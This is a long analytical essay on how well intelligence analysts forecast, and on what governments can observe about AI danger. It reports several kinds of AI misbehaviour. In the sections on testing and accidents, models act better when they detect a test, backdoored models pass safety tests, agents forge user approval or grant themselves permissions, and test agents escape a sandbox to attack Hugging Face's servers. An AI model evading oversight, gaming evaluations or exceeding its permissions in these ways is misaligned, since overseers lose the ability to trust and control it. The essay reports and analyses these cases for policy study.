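Such records measure two skills. Calibration is how closely an analyst's stated confidence matches how often the judgments prove true. For a well-calibrated analyst, about 70 percent of the statements called 70 percent likely are true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but shows no discrimination, because wet and dry days get the same probability.

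### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually combine the two skills in one number, the Brier score. They count an event that happened as 1 and an event that didn't as 0, subtract that number from the stated probability, square the difference, and average the squares:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

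Suppose two analysts judge the same ten statements about a foreign missile programme. The confident one calls each statement 90 percent likely, and the hedger calls each one 60 percent.

| Statements that prove true | Confident analyst (90%) | Hedger (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33 | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24 |
| 9 of 10 | (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09 | (9 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.18 |

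The confident analyst's penalty for a mistake is 81 times her penalty for a success, so with four mistakes she does worse than if she had answered 50 percent throughout. But she scores better than the hedger whenever more than three-quarters of the statements are true.

### Nearly 2,000 officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four schools where armed forces send officers on their way to senior rank: the NATO Defense College, the US National War College, and similar schools in Canada and Norway. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Nineteen classes made 63,130 of these estimates between 2015 and 2023.

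Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Every class was overconfident, as were both soldiers and civilians, and both men and women.

The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped. 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. A group of 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one of the War College classes and was about as overconfident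 as the officials.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked half of the officials questions such as how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the same questions with the names reversed. The two average answers to each question should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and they exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

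Security services usually ask either how likely it is that a rival is building a weapon or how likely it is that the rival is not, but not both. Suppose analysts answer the first question with 60 percent, while equally well-informed colleagues answer the second with 50 percent. An agency that asked only the first question would report a 60 percent chance that the rival is building the weapon. An agency that asked both could average that with the 50 percent chance implied by the second answer and report 55 percent. Friedman suggests that analysts made a similar mistake with Iraq's aluminium tubes, concentrating on the chance of a nuclear programme when they could have divided the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

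Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing by how much. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The effect is real but modest, and 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not test whether the improvement lasted.

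These were quick survey answers, and officials put more work into real assessments. Friedman argues that first impressions still matter, because they anchor later judgments and because leaders often decide without reading much analysis.

### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had made as part of their jobs. The secretariat writes for senior officials across the government. From 2005 to 2011, the division's analysts rated how likely each forecast was, from 0 to 10, in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened.

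About 94 percent of the 1,514 forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074. An analyst who always forecast the overall frequency of such events would have scored 0.240.

The Canadian analysts were somewhat underconfident. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes reduced this gap to 4.6 points by moving most of the numbers one step away from the middle of the scale, so that 7.5 out of 10 became 9 and 9 became 10. But the adjustment also turns 1 in 10 into zero, which no later evidence can raise. A correction that improves the average over 1,500 forecasts could therefore lead an agency to rule out the unlikely event that matters most.

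### Why the two records differ

The two studies asked different questions, so 0.280 and 0.074 are not directly comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The direction of the errors still needs explaining, because the NATO officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts were underconfident.

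The type of question probably accounts for part of the gap. Friedman's officials judged statements that other people had written, on subjects from oil exports to refugees, and few could have known every subject well. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts about the region they covered, and could leave out anything they had no view on. But the difference between judging facts and making forecasts doesn't explain the gap, because Friedman's officials were even more overconfident when they predicted events than when they judged facts.

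Easy questions do not appear to be the main explanation for the Canadian results. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones, but the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on hard questions, and also on those that mattered most to policymakers. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts, and no support for easy topics as the main reason.

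Mandel and Barnes think that accountability made the analysts cautious. A manager reviewed each forecast, colleagues commented on drafts, and the analysts had to defend their work to sceptical readers. Friedman's officials answered alone, and nobody at work would ask them about their answers. Research on forecasting tournaments also suggests that discussion helps. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that those who worked in teams, or had training in probabilistic reasoning, were more accurate.

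Feedback is a weaker explanation, because neither group seems to have learned from regular scores. Mandel and Barnes write that intelligence organizations seldom track their accuracy, and suggest that caution may serve analysts well when they get no systematic feedback. Every class Friedman tested told him that this kind of feedback was new to them.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, for example by giving the same analysts the same questions with and without review. Review alone can't be sufficient, because American reports that many agencies had reviewed did much worse than the Canadian forecasts.

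### Written reports against a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared American intelligence reports with a market run inside the intelligence agencies. Thousands of employees used points to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions, and the price of a share served as the group's probability. Stastny and Lehner had 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports posted on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each forecast seemed to imply.

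The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, while the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were off by 42. The reports also made events sound too likely. Only two of the 22 events that they seemed to put at around 50 percent happened, and only eight of the 24 that they seemed to put at around 70 percent did. The market also overestimated how likely events were, but it was better calibrated overall.

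Market traders had newer information than the reports contained, but this explains little of the difference. When the readers updated their interpretation in light of recent events, the error fell only to 39 points.

David Mandel objected that the readers could not separate what a report said from what they already believed, because the forecasts they had written down beforehand were strongly correlated with the probabilities they took from the reports. Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated anyway. For example, someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out an official forecast will produce two similar lists, because Toronto is warmer in summer. Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's interpretations with the other readers' personal forecasts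 and estimated that personal belief explained only about 12 percent of the variation.

The reply answers the charge of bias fairly well, but not Mandel's other point, that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. If a few experienced analysts working alone could match the market, the market's advantage over the reports may have little to do with the wisdom of crowds. Traders could also choose which questions to forecast, and report writers could not.

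### Words that stand for numbers

The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. Their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered.

Vague wording like this affected the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, in which Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro with American help. Military reviewers put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

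Analysts call phrases that express likelihood "words of estimative probability." British and American agencies now tie these phrases to percentages. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes the British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US phrase | Probability | UK phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
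| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. The two scales can also make allies who agree seem to disagree. If two analysts both think a rival has a 42 percent chance of building a weapon, the one in Washington will call that outcome "unlikely" and the one in London will call it "a realistic possibility".

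A scale helps only if readers know it. In one experiment, readers with no guidance interpreted the American phrases in line with the official ranges about a third of the time. Printing the percentages in brackets after each phrase raised this to two-thirds, while publishing the scale separately did much less. Words also change meaning over time. Sherman Kent's 1964 scale listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", with a range of 87 to 99 percent. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), a survey mostly of students, the middle half of the answers for "highly likely" ran from 80 to 95 percent.

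Weak words cause the most trouble. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" suggests a higher probability. The Canadian researchers had to set aside about a sixth of the forecasts they found because words like these were too imprecise to turn into numbers.

Agreeing on words for probability makes a judgment clearer but not more accurate. Friedman had some officials answer in the phrases that American agencies recommended. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

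### Does a structured method help?

Since the failure over Iraq, agencies have trained analysts in structured techniques, which are set procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. She counts only the inconsistent marks and favours the hypothesis with the fewest.

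The method makes analysts write down alternatives, which the CIA's Iraq analysts did too little. But its arithmetic conflicts with Bayes' rule, because it ignores the evidence for a hypothesis and how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. A hypothesis that four reports strongly support and one strongly contradicts ranks below a hypothesis that one report mildly contradicts and the other four are barely relevant to.

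Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn the method in half a day or to work without it. All then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common twelve features were in it, so the correct answer could be calculated with Bayes' rule, which gave a 46 percent chance that he was from the Conda tribe.

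Of the analysts who used the method, 36 percent chose Conda, compared with 33 percent of the others. The trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence distinguished the tribes. But only three of the 25 used the information on tribe size, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. About a third of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Just five followed the instruction to count only the inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested the method as analysts use it, which may differ from what Heuer intended. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

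The same analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with the method and 154 percent without it. Scaling the probabilities down to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by about a third, though part of that gain is mechanical, since the same correction also makes random numbers more accurate.

Another experiment tested the version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The method did not significantly change how many participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The possibility that a source was lying affected their view of the evidence more than anything else. The real analysts had also dismissed sources who said Iraq had no banned weapons, because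 they suspected deception.

### Machine forecasters as an outside check

During 2026, AI systems came close to the best human forecasters on near-term events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares the two in its FutureEval series. In the spring 2026 round, 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of eleven analyses, ranked bots above the general public and below the best professionals. The bots were nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of the site's users.

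AI models did better on a separate benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that they have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

An intelligence agency could use such systems as a second opinion. They have no budget or published estimate to defend, and staff can ask them the same question every day, worded both ways. Bright Line Watch, which monitors the health of American democracy, offers a possible model. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents experts' forecasts beside those of Metaculus users and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. An agency could do the same for its near-term judgments and investigate any large disagreement.

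It is less clear how much independent skill the machines would bring. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction-market price for some of its questions. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Some of the apparent skill may therefore come from staying close to the market price, and no such price exists for a secret question about a foreign laboratory.

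AI systems that rely on public information also repeat its errors. An AI system reading the news in September 2002 would have found officials presenting the aluminium tubes as though nobody disagreed. To correct this, an agency would have to give the system its classified reports, including the dissents, and the system would then depend on the agency's own intelligence collection.

### Forecasts that take a decade to check

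Nearly all of this research concerns questions that could be answered at once or within about a year. Questions about a new technology take longer to resolve, so officials get little feedback on their judgments. Suppose an analyst says there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will have a certain weapon within ten years. She may be well calibrated, or she may be like Friedman's officials, whose "10 percent" judgments turned out to be true about 30 percent of the time. If she is well calibrated, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without the weapon. If she is like Friedman's officials, the chance is 70 percent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so ten years without the weapon would tell us almost nothing about her calibration. Fifty short-term forecasts at 10 percent would easily distinguish the two cases, because about five of the events would happen in the first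 case and 15 in the second.

The closest thing to a test of how well officials judge a dangerous technology is Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates. According to Friedman, Miller found that the early judgments were quite overconfident and that later ones were better. Analysts can evidently improve, but in this case they had decades to do so, and the atomic bomb was a known device whose requirements did not change much.

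Researchers can break a question that is slow to resolve into several that resolve quickly. Stastny and Lehner replaced vague phrases such as "widespread violence" with definitions, for example at least 100 deaths in fighting between two groups within a week. For a weapon, the quick questions might concern a test, a purchase or a new building. Good scores on these questions would show that an analyst can predict such signs, but not that she can interpret them, and the dispute over the aluminium tubes was entirely about interpretation.

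Some of the most important judgments give no definite date. In a CIA survey of how readers interpret the wording of estimates, 19 percent took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five. If an estimate says that a rival will have a weapon in the next few years and four years pass without one, readers will disagree about whether the estimate was wrong.

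## What governments can observe about AI danger

An analyst who breaks a long-term question about a weapon into shorter-term ones needs something to observe. For Soviet missiles, analysts could observe launch sites. Crews could not fire an ICBM without one, each took at least 18 months to build, satellites could photograph them, and twice as many sites meant roughly twice the danger.

Nothing about an AI system has all of these properties. Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI talks between Washington and Beijing, points out that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads. Companies keep their weights secret, so after an AI accident governments learn how serious it was mainly from whoever caused it. Governments have to rely on less direct evidence, which is not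 equally informative about what AI can do, who has it and what they intend to do with it.

### Computing capacity and the DeepSeek surprise

Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. These data centres are the nearest thing AI has to a launch site, because analysts can photograph them, estimate their power supply and trace sales of chips. But the chips are only part of the sum:

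effective training = chips × time × work that engineers get from each chip-hour

Algorithmic efficiency depends on ideas, which governments usually can't observe until somebody publishes them. A country with a quarter of its rival's chips can match it by finding methods that need a quarter of the computing. A data centre also looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

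In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. The company said that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and that its models had cost far less to develop. American officials had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and many people had assumed that this would keep Chinese developers well behind. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

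The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, argues that the signs of DeepSeek's rise were public. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, describing its ambitions and large new office. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written several times about DeepSeek's abilities. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The article blames intelligence agencies for still spending most of their effort on traditional military threats, and for rules that make it hard for analysts to talk to American technology companies.

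The argument relies on hindsight. If 50 Chinese start-ups had received similar profiles and two of them had gone on to build a leading model, a profile would have implied a 4 percent chance that a given company would do so. Those odds would justify a closer look but not a warning to the president. Outsiders also can't tell what classified reports said. The use of the chatbot at the Pentagon is harder to excuse, since anyone there could have tested it directly.

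After the release, some observers made the opposite mistake. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, but this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Anyone who compared it with an American company's whole budget would have overestimated how much DeepSeek had cut the cost of AI.

### How large is the gap now?

The Huxiu commentary reports a comparison from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0, from China's ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points predicts how often voters would prefer the American model:

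1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A 56 percent preference is a small lead. The commentary also describes the gap as 2.7 percent, but this figure means little because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6 percent.

Other measures give different results. In September 2026 American models held the top six places in the Arena ranking, while seven or eight of the top 20 were Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models, American models had 76 percent of the traffic in September 2025. A year later Chinese models had about three times as much traffic as American ones. This is good evidence of what programmers choose, but they choose on price as well as ability, and the figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer.

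None of these measures concerns danger. Voters in the Arena judge ordinary conversations, so their preferences are little help in identifying which model could break into a power company's network. The ranking also leaves out models that laboratories in either country have not released.

### The hardest simulated network

Governments have set up bodies to run model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, to learn what a model could do in dangerous hands. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models and judged them weaker and less secure than the leading American ones. It didn't need China's help because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so analysts could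 download the models and test them directly, which they can't do with a missile site they have to photograph. But such tests set only a lower limit on the rival's ability. AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that experts spent five months building with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no planted way in, so a model had to find its own. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

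The institute had expected the network to hold for some time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience.

This is strong evidence that the models can find and carry out a new attack, but several conditions made it easier than a real one. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. OpenAI says that when it tests attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. But attempts are not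 independent, OpenAI watches suspicious accounts, and an attack takes more than one answer.

Safeguards would not protect anyone from a thief with stolen weights or a government with a comparable model of its own. Many real networks are also less carefully built than Zero Energy. The test therefore shows fairly well what a model can do on weakly watched networks, but governments still need ordinary intelligence work to learn who has such a model and what they intend to do with it.

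### When a test finds nothing

A few months before the AISI test, the private evaluator Irregular reached a milder conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, since the evaluators used different targets and conditions. But a government that had read only Irregular's report would have struggled to predict AISI's result.

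A small gain on a benchmark can also hide a large change in what a model can do. In Irregular's tests of individual network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. A full attack is a chain of such tasks, so a model that succeeds at 94 percent of steps would finish a 32-step attack about 14 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at 99 percent would finish about 72 percent of the time.

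A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a model can break into hardened networks, and that testers would bring this ability out 70 percent of the time if it existed. If the testers see no success, the probability should fall to

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23 percent.

This is the same reasoning as for unseen launch sites, except that what testers find depends on their skill and budget instead of on cameras. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes earlier AISI tests in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes.

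AISI's tests also go out of date quickly. A model first beat AISI's small corporate network test in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its successor, which was meant to last. An estimate that takes six to eight months to write could cite a test that no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

Testing how a model tends to behave is harder still. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collects evidence that models behave better when they detect a test. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Anthropic researchers have also trained models to misbehave in response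 to a particular trigger, and these models passed standard safety tests.

The same paper notes that models have so far behaved worse in contrived experiments than in ordinary use. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. An official who wants to know how likely it is has reasons to distrust both alarming and reassuring tests.

### A trial with 153 novices

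Results from hacking tests carry over fairly directly to real networks, because a simulated network runs on the same kind of software. Biology results carry over less directly, because someone has to do the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do that work.

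In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 volunteers up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory to carry out, without instruction, tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the chatbots' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

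The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69 percent of them grew cells, against 55 percent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

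So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought "no help" and "AI doubles the odds" equally likely should therefore move only modestly toward "no help" after seeing no significant difference.

The study had about a 95 percent chance of finding no significant result if AI gives no help, and a 64 percent chance if AI doubles the odds of success. A nonsignificant result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI gives no help. For an observer who considered the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, such a result raises the probability of no help from 50 to about 60 percent.

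The result is stronger evidence against a large effect. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

The trial is more useful as a check on expectations. Its designers had assumed that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent in a survey. All overestimated both groups, perhaps because they gave too little weight to hands-on skill, which assessments of biological weapons also tend to neglect. Over the eight weeks, the people without chatbots became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people with chatbots came to find them less helpful. Officials who read about a technology without using it are in the same position as the people without chatbots.

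The real danger could be smaller or greater than the trial suggests. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which is help a novice working alone would not have. But the models are now more than a year old, the volunteers had only four hours' training in using them, and the researchers did not test how AI affects the work of trained scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is relevant to the fear that AI will let amateurs make weapons, but hardly at all to what a state laboratory could do with a current model.

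### Counting accidents

Accidents and misuse happen under real conditions, so they are valuable evidence, but the totals are hard to interpret. According to Huxiu, the Stanford index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. In some cases, software agents forged a user's approval or gave themselves extra permissions. Most cases caused no real harm, and people could presumably switch off many of the systems involved, so the count covers far more than loss of control in the strict sense.

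Three things can raise such a count:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share that somebody reports

If AI use rose by 50 percent in a month and the share of incidents reported rose by 30 percent, the number of reported incidents would rise by 95 percent even if AI misbehaved no more often. In 2002, American analysts similarly mistook more satellite coverage of Iraq for more activity there.

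A single serious case can be more informative than totals because it shows that something can happen, though not how often it will. The Huxiu commentary describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents set up a message board to coordinate. Some 700 of them escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and obtained private data by attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

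A period without accidents is harder to interpret. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. A year without small accidents is reassuring only to someone who expects them to come first. Most respondents also put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce AI risk, supported the survey, and this may have influenced who chose to answer.

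### Who sees the evidence

During the missile gap, the American government owned the cameras it used to look for Soviet missiles, but private companies now hold most of the best evidence about AI. What a government can observe therefore depends heavily on its relations with those companies.

| Evidence | The developer | A government with access agreements | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Every training run | Chip sales, and what the company tells it | Buildings, power supplies and trade records |
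| Unreleased models | All test results | Results of the tests the company permits | Very little until release |
| Misuse | Users' requests and account records | Cases the company reports | Cases made public |

What governments know about AI misuse depends heavily on what companies choose to report. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to gather information on American naval forces. American intelligence agencies may already have known about the user, but Anthropic had the user's requests to Claude.

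Governments also rely on companies' accounts of their own accidents. According to Huxiu, OpenAI itself wrote the 37-page report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found agreement that the American government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. *Off Target* adds that an outsider can hardly judge whether a developer has done enough to make its models behave as intended. An intelligence agency in this position is like the analysts of the 1950s who received the Air Force's conclusions about missile sites but not its data.

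### Reading intelligence with AI

Analysts increasingly use AI to weigh this evidence. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN) that American forces used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that tools such as Claude sifted satellite and signals data to suggest targets.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes a false report, circulated in the American military that spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with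 secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation to board the ship.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon did not answer its questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Later accounts all repeat CNN, so they do not independently confirm the story, though some add details. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound, but ten days later the Huxiu commentary said it was carrying the parts to Iran. The story is credible enough to take seriously, but no government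 has confirmed it.

If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first. The chatbot's guess would probably have drawn questions if the analyst had forwarded it as a guess, but in the standard format it looked as if it had passed the usual checks. Officials had a similar effect on the 2002 White Paper when they edited out phrases such as "we assess". Analysts made errors like this long before chatbots, and one case can't show whether AI makes them more common. But if a tool errs as often as a person and produces ten times as many reports, reviewers have ten times as many errors to catch.

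Those reviewers may also be getting less careful. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school which found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the answers, and may follow answers they know are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence. An analyst who already suspects a hidden weapons programme and asks a chatbot leading questions about it is highly vulnerable to this.

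Shared tools could also make separate agencies less likely to catch one another's mistakes. If five agencies consult the same model about the same intercepts, they may reach matching judgments that deserve little more weight than one. When the subject is AI itself, the analysts may be using a model from a company whose products or Chinese competitors they are trying to assess.

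## What states say about AI risk and why they disagree

Governments that depend on companies for much of their evidence about AI still have to tell the public how dangerous they think it is. Their published positions are short and rarely contradict one another on facts, but they differ greatly in emphasis. Outsiders can't always tell whether the emphasis reflects what officials believe.

### The official texts

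ODNI's March 2026 assessment devotes about a page to AI. Near the start, it says that humans must keep control of AI and of how people use it. It then argues that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China is the most capable rival and aims to take the lead by 2030. It notes that armed forces have already used AI in choosing targets, and that AI could help design weapons and affect cyber operations. It adds that such uses need careful engineering to limit the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys them widely, but it says nothing more about AI systems acting by themselves.

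Elsewhere in the document, the analysts say how likely their judgments are. They write that Beijing "probably" will keep preparing for unification with Taiwan short of conflict, and that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. On the AI page they use no such word for any danger, so nobody will be able to score it the way Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian forecasts. Analysts were more definite in the 2025 edition, where they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news.

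In 2026 the analysts also left AI out of their pages on weapons of mass destruction and on hacking, where a reader might expect it. The weapons pages name bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing as advances that could lead to new biological threats. The hacking pages cover China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs.

Timing may explain some of this. The analysts used information available up to 14 March and focused on the following year. They finished before any model had beaten the British institute's small network test, and four months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, so their page is a poor guide to what the agencies think in December.

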